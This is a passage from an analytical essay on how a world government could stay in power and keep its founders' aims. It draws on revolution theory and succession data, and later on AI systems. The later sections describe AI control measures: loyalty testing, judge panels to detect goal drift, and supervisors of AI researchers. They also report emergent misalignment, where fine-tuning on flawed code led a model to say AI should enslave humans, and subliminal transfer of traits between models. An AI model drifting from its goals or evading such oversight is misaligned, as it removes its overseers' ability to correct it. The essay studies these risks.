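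Refusal is an unreliable check, though. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The authorities court-martialled him, and other commanders carried out the orders. Enforcers can also refuse for bad reasons, as when the German army's leaders declined to defend an elected government. Greitens notes that when soldiers refuse to repress protests, their refusal may lead to democracy or to another autocracy.

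The possibility of refusal affects what rulers try to do. A leader who expects half his officers to reject an order may never give it, and he may learn from their complaints that a policy has become intolerable. A fully obedient force would neither restrain him nor warn him. It would carry out his mistaken orders, and protesters could not win any of its members over.

A singleton could design its machines to obey the law rather than any individual, and to reject orders to shut down a legislature or arrest judges. They might be more reliable than people in some ways, because nobody could bribe them or threaten their families. But whoever controls an AI system's training could remove this restriction from every copy at once, whereas a government cannot easily change its soldiers' consciences. The power to change that training would therefore need at least as many safeguards as the command of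 the army. Several bodies, each with its own technical staff, would have to approve every change and be able to confirm that the machines in service matched what they had approved.

Keeping people in a few essential positions would let humans still refuse some orders, with modest drawbacks. For example, the singleton could require human officers to authorise any use of lethal force inside the domain, or give them the keys needed to move large numbers of armed machines. These officers would slow the singleton down and could themselves take part in a coup. They would also need enough time and information to judge each order, which an officer who approves hundreds of machine recommendations an hour doesn't have. If the officers never refuse even the unlawful orders that auditors slip in as tests, the human check has probably stopped working.

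## Keeping the consent or acquiescence of the population

Ordinary people can refuse orders just as soldiers can. They can strike, stop paying taxes, block roads or declare their region independent, and no government employs enough police to force everyone to cooperate at once. A singleton needs only its population's acquiescence, not its enthusiasm, meaning that people obey because they see no better option. Acquiescence is hard to measure because people who put up with a government often behave just like its supporters.

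### Hidden preferences and sudden revolt

In *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989), the economist Timur Kuran argues that people who come to dislike their government hide it for as long as the opposition looks weak. He calls this preference falsification. In his model, each person has a private opinion *x* between 0 (entirely for the government) and 1 (entirely for the opposition), but must publicly back one side. If *S* is the share of society that a person expects to back the opposition, they will back it too when

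*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*).

Here *F* and *f* are the social rewards for siding with the opposition and the government, and each grows with the size of that side. *N* is the satisfaction of being honest, which increases as someone's public position gets closer to their private one. The formula doesn't include the benefits of a better government, because one person's choice hardly affects who wins. Someone who hates the government may therefore cheer for it until *S* gets high enough, and then switch.

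The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, had already called this switching point a threshold, meaning the proportion of a group a person would have to see join a riot before joining. The University of Rochester's *COU 4*, a teaching exercise on Kuran's model, links thresholds to danger, because protesting with a handful of others can get you killed, while protesting with thousands is fairly safe and may bring the government down.

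Suppose ten people all want their government gone, and each will protest once a certain number of others are doing so.

| Person | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others needed at first | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Others needed after B changes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

At first, A protests alone because nobody is willing to be second. Then an official insults B, who becomes willing to join one other person. B joins A, C joins those two, D joins those three, and so on until all ten people are protesting.

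The average threshold has fallen only from 4.6 to 4.5. A ruler who knew everyone's threshold to within one couldn't tell whether to expect one protester or ten. A low average doesn't guarantee a large protest. If A's threshold is 0 and everyone else's is 2, the average is only 1.8, but A protests alone.

Real rulers have known much less than this. In September 1977, the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, 16 months before he fled. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told his associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. In early 1917, Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that older men like him wouldn't live to see Russia's great revolution. Two days before the monarchy fell, the Tsarina dismissed a general strike in the capital as the work of hooligans who would probably stay at home if the weather were colder.

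In *Now out of Never*, his 1991 article on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, Kuran argues that East Europeans misled even themselves by hiding their opinions, because each took the others' silence for acceptance. He later told the online magazine Persuasion that hidden preferences also help explain why the Arab Spring, the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's first election victory were such surprises.

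Kuran's theory is more useful for explaining surprise revolutions than for preventing them. Nobody can directly observe the threshold at which a person would join a revolt, and a frightened population looks much like a contented one. Kuran also chose revolutions that surprised people and left out slower conflicts, such as long civil wars. Surveillance would help a singleton somewhat, since it could read messages that the Shah's police never saw. But it would also need to know what people would do if thousands of others were already marching, and they may not know that themselves. Ronald Wintrobe pointed out in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998) that the more people fear a ruler, the less he can learn from what they say.

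Kuran thinks this uncertainty also explains why revolutionaries often turn to repression and indoctrination once they are in power, even against people who risked their lives for the revolution. The new rulers remember how quickly the last government's support collapsed. A singleton that came to power through a revolution might be harsh for the same reason.

### How regions break away

Secession requires a territory, a shared identity and low thresholds for joining in. People also need to believe that independence is possible, and success elsewhere can quickly persuade them that it is. Estonia declared its laws superior to Soviet ones in November 1988, and by the end of 1990 every other Soviet republic had declared its own sovereignty. Mark Beissinger argues in *Nationalist Mobilization and the Collapse of the Soviet State* (2002) that each movement's success encouraged the next, including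 where independence had previously had little support.

Governments often try to deter other regions from seceding by making an example of the first one that tries. In *Reputation and Civil War* (2009), Barbara Walter found that governments facing many potential separatists were less willing to compromise with the first ones. A world government would face all of today's separatist movements, so it would have an unusually strong reason to fight over a region worth little in itself.

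A singleton could let a region leave its member state and form a new one under the world government. Switzerland did something similar in 1979, when Jura separated from the canton of Bern and became its own canton. Forming a new member state would satisfy people who mainly want to be free of their neighbours, but not those who reject the world government itself. The singleton couldn't grant them full independence and remain supreme.

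### Prosperity and public services

Public goods can keep a large winning coalition loyal, as selectorate theory predicts. They may also discourage everyone else from revolting, because people with jobs and working hospitals have more to lose.

Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti tested part of this idea in 2004, with data on 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999. Because war also harms the economy, they used changes in rainfall to isolate the effect of growth on war. They found that when growth was five percentage points lower, the risk of civil conflict the following year rose by about half. Antonio Ciccone disputed this in 2011, finding that the link with rainfall weakened or disappeared when he used newer data and measured rainfall differently.

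Prosperity doesn't guarantee acquiescence. Iran's economy had grown very fast for more than a decade before the Shah's troubles began. A singleton that relied on prosperity would also have to survive every long slump, and in a worldwide slump people would have only one government to blame.

### Representation and equal recognition

The political scientist Alexander Wendt thinks material benefits don't provide a large part of what people want. In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (Wendt, 2003), he argues that people will often risk their lives for recognition. Recognition means, at a minimum, that others accept them as independent persons with rights. People may also want respect for what makes them or their group distinctive, and they remain vulnerable as long as outsiders don't recognise their group.

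Following Hegel, Wendt argues that unequal recognition is unstable in the long run. Holding down people who resent their position takes a lot of resources, and the rulers don't get the recognition they want, because they place little value on praise from people they consider worthless. He concludes that a world empire could break up even if it held a monopoly of force, and that the ability to stop secession would protect it only temporarily. A world state that recognised all persons and groups as equals, and enforced that recognition, would remove the main motive for revolt.

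He expects competition between states to lead to such an order, perhaps within 100 to 200 years. As weapons improve, war becomes more destructive, and small states and groups acquire weapons that threaten even great powers. The great powers should eventually prefer binding law to living with growing threats. His claim about stability doesn't depend on this forecast and is more useful for judging a singleton.

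Wendt replies to two common objections. The first is that nationalism will defeat any world state. He points out that in 1945 most people lived in empires that didn't recognise them as full subjects, and says a world state would have to accept their nations rather than suppress them. The second is that a world government would be too remote from its citizens. He thinks representative bodies, and leaving decisions to lower levels of government where possible, would reduce this problem, as they do in large democracies. He adds that people may also accept a government because it protects their equality and makes them better off.

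Ayşe Zarakol's *Sovereign equality as misrecognition* (2018) rejects Wendt's premise that unequal orders eventually fail, and argues that social hierarchies are very stable. Those at the top can get something close enough to recognition to satisfy them, while stigma traps those at the bottom in their role. Wendt accepts that unequal orders have lasted for long periods, because people may put safety first, believe they deserve their position or be unable to organise. He says only that such orders fail "in the long run", without saying how long that is, so a world empire that lasted a thousand years and then collapsed would be consistent with both views.

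Korab-Karpowicz, who surveyed the debate on world government, concludes that a world state is not necessary, inevitable or desirable, partly because separate nation-states support diversity. Wendt would reply that groups can keep their differences inside a world state, but they would then depend on its protection.

Data on rebellions gives Wendt some support over shorter periods. In *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* (2010), Lars-Erik Cederman, Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min found that ethnic groups around the world between 1946 and 2005 were more likely to rebel if they had no share in central government, especially if they had recently lost their share. Sharing central power therefore seems to matter, as well as having formal rights.

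Self-government for regions is riskier. Valerie Bunce noted in *Subversive Institutions* (1999) that the three communist federations, the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia, all broke up along their internal borders. Their republics had parliaments, leaders and official boundaries, which are much of what an independent state needs. A singleton that gave its regions similar institutions would need to give regional leaders reasons to stay, such as a real share of power at the centre.

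Free elections would also help the singleton learn how much support it has. Kuran defines a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot, so an honest secret ballot reveals what people otherwise hide. A government that allowed one might lose office, but it would be less likely to be surprised by mass protests.

### Manipulating what people know

Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman argue in *Spin Dictators* (2022) that many modern autocrats rely less on terror than on convincing people that they are competent and democratic. They hold elections, tolerate a few critical newspapers and quietly bribe or harass the educated minority who could expose them. Open violence would undermine this image, because a popular leader shouldn't need it.

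Peru under Alberto Fujimori shows how much such rulers value television. His intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, recorded the bribes he paid, and John McMillan and Pablo Zoido's *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004) analyses those records. A television owner typically received about a hundred times as much as a politician or a judge. But in September 2000, one small cable channel that Montesinos had not bribed broadcast a video of him bribing a congressman, and Fujimori's government fell within about two months.

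Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya found a similar weakness on a much larger scale when they compared the spread of 3G mobile internet with surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries (*3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, 2021). Approval of governments fell as people got access, but only in countries that didn't censor the internet. This suggests that censorship protects a government's approval, though governments that censor well probably differ in other ways too.

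Censorship may work even when it is easy to bypass. Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students in Beijing free tools for reaching blocked websites (*The Impact of Media Censorship*, 2019). Access alone had little effect, since many students never used it to read foreign news. When the experimenters also encouraged students to read foreign news for a few months, the students kept reading it afterwards and became more critical of the government.

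A singleton could control information more completely than a national government can, because no foreign broadcaster or scientist would be beyond its reach. In April 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet government announced the accident. A world government could silence workers like these, but then it might not hear about its own accidents in time to respond.

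### Repression and the record of civil resistance

Repression raises people's thresholds by making protest more dangerous. It can also stop a revolt from spreading by removing someone whose protest would have brought out the next person. In the ten-person revolt, arresting someone with a threshold of *n* leaves *n* people in the street, so arresting B leaves only A, while arresting J leaves nine protesters. The ruler has to know whom to arrest, and any arrest may anger others enough to lower their thresholds.

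Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected the best-known data on how often resistance succeeds. For *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), they examined 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Non-violent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. When Chenoweth updated the figures in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), both success rates had fallen sharply.

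| Campaigns | Non-violent successes | Violent successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–2006 | 53% | 26% |
| 2010–2019 | Under 34% | 8% |

Non-violent campaigns tend to be bigger than violent ones, since almost anyone can join a boycott or a strike. When they get big enough, soldiers and officials may start to change sides. Part of the gap in success rates could arise because people may choose peaceful methods where the government already looks weak. The data also leaves out movements that never reached 1,000 people, including many that failed early.

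Chenoweth thinks the recent decline is partly due to smaller campaigns. Average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. Organisers also came to rely more on street marches than on strikes, while governments got better at dividing and discrediting movements.

Chenoweth had earlier noticed that no campaign in the original data failed if at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. Worldwide, that would be about 290 million people. The threshold isn't reliable, since Bahrain's 2011 uprising passed it and still failed.

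A singleton should find the figures for secession more reassuring. Only four of the 41 violent secession campaigns in the original data succeeded, and none of the few non-violent ones did. But separations by agreement, such as Czechoslovakia's, don't count as campaigns. The dissolution of the Soviet Union also shows that many regions can leave at once if the central government stops resisting.

### No refuge, no sponsor and no richer neighbour

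Bostrom lists several things that can limit the damage when a single state goes wrong:

- more successful states may overtake it;
- other states may invade or intervene;
- some of its people may emigrate;
- foreign science and technology may reach it;
- better societies elsewhere may serve as models for reform or revolution.

None of these would operate in a bad singleton. Bostrom suggests that a good one might preserve different kinds of society within its domain, so that people could still move between them and copy what worked.

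Foreign support has often been decisive in rebellions. France sent troops and ships to help the American rebels, and India's army ensured Bangladesh's independence in 1971. Chenoweth and Stephan found that help from a foreign state made violent campaigns more likely to succeed. Rebels against a singleton would have no foreign state to help them or shelter their leaders.

The lack of a refuge abroad would sometimes hurt the government, though. In 1980, Cuba let about 125,000 people, many of them discontented, leave for the United States. A singleton would have to keep such people. Its rulers couldn't flee either, which might make them fight longer to stay in power. Daniel Krcmaric argues in *The Justice Dilemma* (2020) that leaders guilty of atrocities have clung to power more stubbornly since the threat of international prosecution made exile less safe.

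The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that comparison with the outside world helped bring down communism. In an Econlib (2005) post previewing his chapter *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008), he argued that totalitarian states have had to let future leaders see the outside world, because the states would otherwise fall dangerously behind their rivals. Contact with freer and richer societies then demoralised those leaders. Boris Yeltsin, for example, wrote that a visit to a Houston supermarket in 1989 had made him despair for the Soviet people. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals to keep up with and no richer society to hide, so Caplan considers movement towards world government the main political danger.

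He has estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours quotes this figure and very roughly estimates the chance of stable totalitarianism in general at below 1% over about the next century. Both estimates account for the possibility that such a government never forms, so neither measures how stable one would be.

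The evidence for Caplan's argument is mixed. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller used surveys from the late 1980s to compare East Germans who could receive West German television with those who couldn't (*Opium for the Masses*, 2009). The viewers were more satisfied with their government, perhaps because the programmes entertained them. But Caplan is mainly concerned with elites, who may have reacted differently from ordinary viewers.

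Five communist governments also survived, in China, Vietnam, Laos, North Korea and Cuba, while ten in Eastern Europe and Mongolia fell. *Why Communism Did Not Collapse* (Dimitrov, 2013) gives institutional adaptation as an important reason for their survival. North Korea has survived beside a far richer country with the same language. A government can therefore be weakened when its people compare their lives with life abroad, yet still stay in power.

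### When every war is a civil war

People would still feel loyal to their own nations and groups under a world government. Kenneth Waltz warned in *Theory of International Politics* that the prospect of world government would be "an invitation to prepare for world civil war". If the central government controlled everything, each group would have more reason to seize it, or to secede before another group seized it.

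Replacing wars between states with civil wars would not necessarily make the world safer. In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), James Fearon and David Laitin counted both kinds between 1945 and 1999. About 127 civil wars killed at least 16.2 million people, while 25 wars between states killed about 3.3 million. The typical civil war lasted around six years, compared with about three months for a war between states. A well-armed singleton might end its civil wars sooner, but it could also misjudge how long they would last, since few governments in those 127 wars expected to fight for six years.

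A commenter on Caplan's Econlib post noted that rulers often justify extraordinary powers by pointing to an external enemy, which a world despot wouldn't have. He could blame internal enemies instead, as Stalin did, but that means accusing some of his own subjects.

A shared government might also help a revolt spread. When Poland's communists lost power in 1989, East Germans still had to guess whether their own rulers would be equally weak. In a singleton, people everywhere would face the same rulers, so if the government gave in to one region, all the others would learn something about how weak it was. Whether they acted on that knowledge would depend on how far they saw that region's cause as their own.

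### A government that doesn't need its people

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that a dominant institution run by aligned AI systems would have little to fear from popular opposition. If machines grew the food, ran the power stations and did the policing, a general strike would do the government almost no harm. Even a crowd of 290 million might achieve nothing, because there would be no human soldiers to win over. People would probably realise this, and many might never think protest worth the risk.

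The same change would remove a reason to treat people well. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that once states and companies no longer need ordinary people's work, they will lose their incentive to care about them. The series is about powerful actors in general, but the danger would be greatest under a singleton, because nobody could move to a country that still needed them.

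The claim about consent holds only if the AI systems stay loyal and do all the essential work, including repairing each other and making their own chips. Opponents must also have no comparable AI or weapons of mass destruction. The institution's own goal must not require consent either, since a machine government meant to carry out the voters' wishes would still have to ask them. Until automation was complete, people could still stop the power stations and chip factories by refusing to work, so the government would need their acquiescence while it replaced them.

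## Preserving its purpose through succession, drift and disaster

A singleton could stay supreme and still fail its founders, because the people or machines in charge may come to pursue different aims. The Chinese Communist Party set out to abolish private ownership. It stayed in power after Mao Zedong died in 1976, but its policies changed so much that China had two stock exchanges by the end of 1990.

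A singleton that changes its aims still meets Bostrom's definition, which doesn't specify what those aims must be. But its new leaders may also stop caring about supremacy. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev had enough troops in Eastern Europe to keep its communist governments in power, as earlier Soviet leaders had done in Hungary and Czechoslovakia, but he chose not to use them. A singleton's leaders could likewise let it end while its army and police were intact.

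### When the ruler dies

Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. In his Econlib (2005) post, he notes that the Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death. He asks whether totalitarian regimes are bound to be short-lived or whether the world has been lucky. If it was luck, future totalitarians could learn from these cases, so he considers any technology that helps solve the succession problem a great danger.

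A cure for ageing would be the most obvious example. Stalin had a programme to extend his own life, and according to 80,000 Hours, Caplan gives an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if it had succeeded. But *AGI and Lock-in* reports an estimate by the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg that ending ageing would extend the average dictator's rule by only four years, or about a third, from about 12 years.

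Both could be right, because Sandberg's average includes many dictators whose rivals remove them in the first few years. Stalin was already what Svolik calls an established autocrat. The danger comes mainly from the few rulers who become established, and we can learn little about them from an average.

But even on Caplan's estimate, an undying Stalin could eventually have lost power. Caplan gave the estimate in 2018, 65 years after Stalin's death. An 80% chance of lasting 65 years means a yearly risk of losing power of about 0.34% if the risk is constant, which happens to match the average empire in Ciliberti's data. At that rate, Stalin would have had even odds of lasting about 200 years and a 3% chance of lasting 1,000.

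Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while democratic leaders still average about 55. Better medicine may partly explain this, or dictators may have become better at holding on to power. An elderly leadership can go through several successions in a short time. Three Soviet leaders died between November 1982 and March 1985, and the Politburo then chose Gorbachev, who was 54.

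It isn't obvious why new leaders should change so much. One reader quoted in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6* suggests that the first dictator gets rid of everyone nearly as ruthless as he is, so his successor is bound to be milder. The same reader thinks a family dynasty might avoid this by raising equally brutal heirs, as in North Korea, where power has passed from father to son twice. Another reader doubts that brutality passes down so reliably. Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, says that even in North Korea each succession brought differences in personality, health and competence.

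A founder might try to protect his aims by picking a successor who shares his policies. Torigian (2023), in *A Hard Act to Follow*, disputes the usual account of the power struggles after Stalin and Mao. He said in Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023) that they were not between competing policy platforms. If so, a candidate's known policies may be a poor guide to who will win or what the winner will do. Within weeks of Stalin's death, his feared security chief Lavrentiy Beria arranged an amnesty that freed about a million prisoners. Beria's rivals had him shot that December and then freed many more, so in this case Stalin's death seems to have mattered more than who replaced him.

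### Choosing a successor in advance

In Europe between 1000 and 1800, a monarch's death was often followed by civil war or war with other states, according to OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022). Rulers could reduce the uncertainty by naming an heir. Kokkonen and Sundell explain in *Delivering Stability* (2014) that without one, nobles can't count on the next ruler to reward their loyalty, so they start preparing for a fight. But they also note that an heir has a strong motive to overthrow the ruler, and that his position helps him gather supporters.

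Primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits, is a compromise. Everyone knows who the heir is, and he is usually young enough to wait. Kokkonen and Sundell tested the idea on 961 monarchs in 42 European states. They counted monarchs as deposed if domestic opponents killed them or forced them to abdicate, or if they died in a civil war.

| Who succeeds | Monarchs | Deposed | Average reign | Average age gap to successor |
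|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldest son | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Someone the elite elects | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Eldest brother | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

Dividing the share of monarchs deposed by the average length of a reign gives a rough yearly risk of deposition of 0.7% under primogeniture, 4% under election and 6% when brothers inherited. Timing could explain some of the difference, because primogeniture spread while the murder of monarchs was becoming rarer anyway. Kokkonen and Sundell tried to allow for this by adjusting for trends over time, parliaments and the age of each state, and by comparing each state before and after it changed its succession rules. They conclude that primogeniture substantially reduced the risk.

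Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* describes a later study of 27 monarchies in which primogeniture was also associated with fewer civil wars at successions. The other succession rules produced adult kings who were readier for battle, but that advantage would matter less to a singleton, which would have no foreign enemies.

Stability had other sources besides primogeniture. *Blood Is Thicker than Water* (Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that living relatives protected monarchs against challenges from the elite, and that female relatives also reduced the risk from within the family. *Sons and Lovers* (Wang, 2018) compares more than 1,000 Chinese and European monarchs and disputes the view that European rulers were exceptionally secure. It puts more weight on customs of marriage and inheritance than earlier studies did.

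An orderly succession can keep a dynasty on the throne without preserving its policies. Henry VIII's three children succeeded him in the order he had set. The Church of England became firmly Protestant under Edward VI, returned to Rome under Mary I and broke away again under Elizabeth I, all between 1547 and 1559.

Parties can also change direction even when power passes peacefully. Kokkonen and Sundell mention Mexico's PRI as a rare autocratic party that managed a series of peaceful successions. The party nationalised the oil industry in 1938, and by the early 1990s it was selling state banks and companies to private owners. A singleton with perfect rules for choosing leaders could still change direction with each new leader.

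### Clauses nobody may amend

A singleton's founders could try to bind their successors with a constitution. Germany's Basic Law, for example, forbids any amendment that would abolish human dignity, democracy or the division of the country into states. In *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017), the legal scholar Yaniv Roznai found unamendable provisions in 17% of the constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944 and in 54% of those adopted between 1989 and 2013.

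These clauses can't last longer than the constitutions that contain them. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that national constitutions since 1789 have typically lasted only 19 years, and that those that are easier to amend tend to last longer. An order that forbids all change to its aims may therefore give its opponents a reason to replace the whole constitution.

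Judges can also nullify an entrenched clause without anyone amending it. Honduras's 1982 constitution limited presidents to a single term and forbade changes to that limit. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the limit violated other rights. The clause's text stayed in the constitution, but President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term two years later.

### Storing a purpose as a mind

Written rules are a poor record of what their authors wanted. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, points out that nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would think about dilemmas created by new technology. It argues that AGI would let founders leave behind a mind that could answer such questions.

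If scientists learned to copy a human brain into a computer in enough detail, an institution could store its founders' minds. Otherwise, it could store AI systems that had questioned the founders about many borderline cases and learned the reasons behind their answers. The institution's purpose could be complicated, such as keeping all major decisions democratic, or doing whatever a particular group would have wanted.

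The institution would then have to keep the stored mind from changing. Because the mind is a long string of digits, a computer can copy it exactly. The simplest protection is to keep several copies, compare them regularly and correct any digit that differs from the majority.

Suppose each copy of a digit has a one in a thousand chance of becoming corrupted between checks. With three copies, the majority would be wrong about three times in a million. If storing the mind takes 10^15 digits, that still means about three billion errors per check. With 11 copies, the expected number falls to about one error every two checks, and with 21 copies to about one error every three trillion checks. Modern error-correcting codes give the same protection with much less storage.

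A mind can also go wrong while running if a faulty chip miscalculates. To prevent this, several machines could perform each step and pass on the most common result. According to Finnveden and colleagues, a calculation of *w* steps then takes a number of operations proportional to *w* log *w*. Going from 10^12 steps to 10^18 would increase the number of operations per step by only about half.

This works only if errors are independent. A meteor that hits a data centre destroys every copy inside it, so the institution would have to spread its copies around the world and replace any it lost. If it had ten sites, each with a 1% yearly chance of destruction, and replaced its losses once a year, the chance of losing all ten in the same year would be one in 10^20. The sites would also need everything required to rebuild the institution, including energy, machinery and AI systems. Then only a worldwide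 disaster or deliberate action could destroy it.

Formation Research accepts this argument and finds it worrying. To weaken a bad lock-in, it proposes measures such as adding random errors to the AI in charge and building in regular restarts. It admits that the errors would also make the AI worse at useful work, and that an AI able to redesign itself could remove the restarts.

### Natural disasters

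Finnveden and colleagues cite Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance this century of causing human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. If the risk per century stayed the same, the chance of surviving a million years would be about 37%. Such disasters are therefore almost irrelevant to a singleton that hopes to last a thousand years, but they could easily end a human one that hopes to last a million.

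Lesser disasters are much more common and might still bring down a government. In 2022 the volcanologists Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani put the chance of a magnitude 7 eruption this century at about one in six, or about 0.18% a year. The last was Tambora in 1815, and the following summer was so cold that crops failed in Europe and North America, causing food riots. If one in three such eruptions caused a singleton to collapse, eruptions alone would account for nearly all of the 0.07% yearly risk that allows even odds of lasting a thousand years.

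Supervolcanoes and large asteroids threaten the whole world mainly because they throw up enough dust to block sunlight for several years. An institution run by machines could survive this on nuclear power or stored fuel. Human diseases would not affect it, and a harmful computer virus would be very unlikely to evolve by accident, because error correction would remove almost all random copying errors.

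A singleton would have to keep its people fed through a disaster. The world's cereal stocks would last only about four months at normal rates of use, so it would have to store far more food or be able to grow it without sunlight. If it protected its data centres and let its people starve, it might remain supreme, but it would fail at almost any purpose its founders were likely to give it.

A human government needs successors for its leaders as well as backup buildings. In April 2010 a plane crash near Smolensk killed Poland's president, the head of its central bank and the commanders of all its armed services. The speaker of parliament took over as acting president, deputies filled the other posts and the country held an election that summer. The government kept working because people knew who was next in line and accepted the rule.

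The Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, probably within one or two billion years for complex life. To survive that, a singleton would need copies of itself beyond the Earth.

### Judges, resets and supervisors

Preserving a mind perfectly is useless if the systems running the institution stop following it. Those systems have to learn about a changing world, and what they learn might change their goals. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore suggests starting an unchanged copy of the original mind to judge each important or unfamiliar decision. The copy has had no time to drift, and it needs to learn only enough about the world to understand the case.

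But the way someone briefs a judge may influence the ruling. To reduce this influence, the institution could start several copies of the judge, present the arguments to each in a different order and let some of them advise on how to brief the others. The copies would then discuss the case together.

They would also need a way to distinguish drift from a sensible response to new facts. Suppose a singleton exists to preserve democracy, and an AI system with years of experience concludes that elections should end because voters are so easy to manipulate. Supervisors could give an unchanged copy of the system an accurate summary of the argument. If the copy is confident that ending elections breaks a rule it never wanted broken, the experienced system has probably drifted. Another warning sign would be judges reaching different conclusions because of something they agree is irrelevant, such as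 the order in which they heard the evidence.

Most work would never reach a judge. An AI system with a routine job could return to a thoroughly tested state every day, so it never built up much experience. Research takes longer, so supervisors who had spent less time on the subject would have to approve each new idea or design. They might not be able to tell whether every decision was right, but they would only need to stop disastrous ones. Testers would also keep checking the researchers for changes in their goals, as they would check armed machines for disloyalty.

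Finnveden and colleagues think a complicated purpose would be safest with a central interpreter. If each system interpreted the purpose on its own, their interpretations might slowly diverge until parts of the institution came into conflict. Instead, systems could send unclear cases to the central interpreter. The interpreter itself might go wrong, so they suggest having several and settling any disagreement between them before other systems act on the ruling.

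Some questions might keep dividing the judges or changing their goals. A very cautious institution could then choose a poor but safe option, and train simpler AI systems to recognise the troublesome argument and keep it away from the others. It could also ban whole areas of philosophy, or stop technological progress so that unfamiliar cases rarely came up. If it stopped progress too early, it might never develop the means to leave the Earth.

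### The arithmetic of a vote

The institution could also put each important decision to a vote. Suppose there are 11 judges and each has an independent 1% chance of having drifted. The decision goes wrong only if at least six have drifted, and the probability of that is

Σ C(11, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(11 − *k*), for *k* from 6 to 11.

Here C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of 11. The sum is about 4.4 × 10^−10, or roughly four in ten billion. This assumes all drifted judges vote the same way. If they drifted in different directions, a wrong majority would be less likely.

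Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance that something shifts all 11 judges at once, such as a misleading briefing or a flaw they have shared since their creation. The total risk is then just over 0.1%, about two million times as high as before. Adding more judges won't bring it below 0.1%, because the shared cause would affect them too.

| Each judge's independent chance of drift | One judge | Three judges | 11 judges | 11 judges, plus a 0.1% chance of a shared cause |
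|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.03% | 0.00000004% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 75% | 75% |

In the last row, a vote makes matters worse because most judges have probably drifted, so the institution would need to start unchanged judges for each case instead of letting the same 11 serve for centuries.

Even a tiny risk of error in each vote adds up over enough votes. An institution that held a thousand such votes a year for a million years would have about a 36% chance of at least one wrong majority, even if the judges' errors were independent. A single wrong decision might do little harm if a later panel could reverse it. But if the decision changed how the institution chose its judges, perhaps no later panel would share the original goals.

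Shared causes may be hard to rule out if the judges are all copies of one AI system. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and their colleagues gave one language model a preference for owls and had it produce lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, though the lists never mentioned them. This generally happened only when the two models started from the same base model. A more varied panel might therefore be safer, but the institution would have to make sure that all the judges understood its purpose the same way.

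### Learning and the meaning of words

Error correction guarantees that a computer stores its data correctly and follows its program, but it doesn't stop an AI system's goals from changing because of what the system learns. If engineers could keep a system's goals completely separate from the rest of its thinking, the institution would only have to preserve the goals. But human values seem to be mixed up with habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and the same may be true of AGI.

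Current AI systems can change in this way. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and their colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The examples contained nothing about politics or human beings, yet the model then sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, it gave answers hostile to human interests about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. A dominant institution would test its systems after teaching them anything new and would probably notice such a large change, but it might miss smaller ones.

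Words can also change meaning. Most goals depend on concepts such as "person" or "vote", and a system's understanding of them may change as it learns more. Suppose the founders said that every person should have one vote, and people later became able to make digital copies of themselves. If each copy counts as a person, someone could win an election by making a billion of them, but if none count, the singleton might be denying the vote to billions of people. The founders' rule doesn't settle which option they would have chosen.

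Finnveden and colleagues would put such a question to judges who knew the founders' views in detail. Sometimes there may be no right answer, because the founders never had an opinion on the matter. The judges could still make a ruling that everyone follows, which would prevent conflict between parts of the institution. But each such ruling would be a new decision, and a long series of them could move the institution far from its original purpose.

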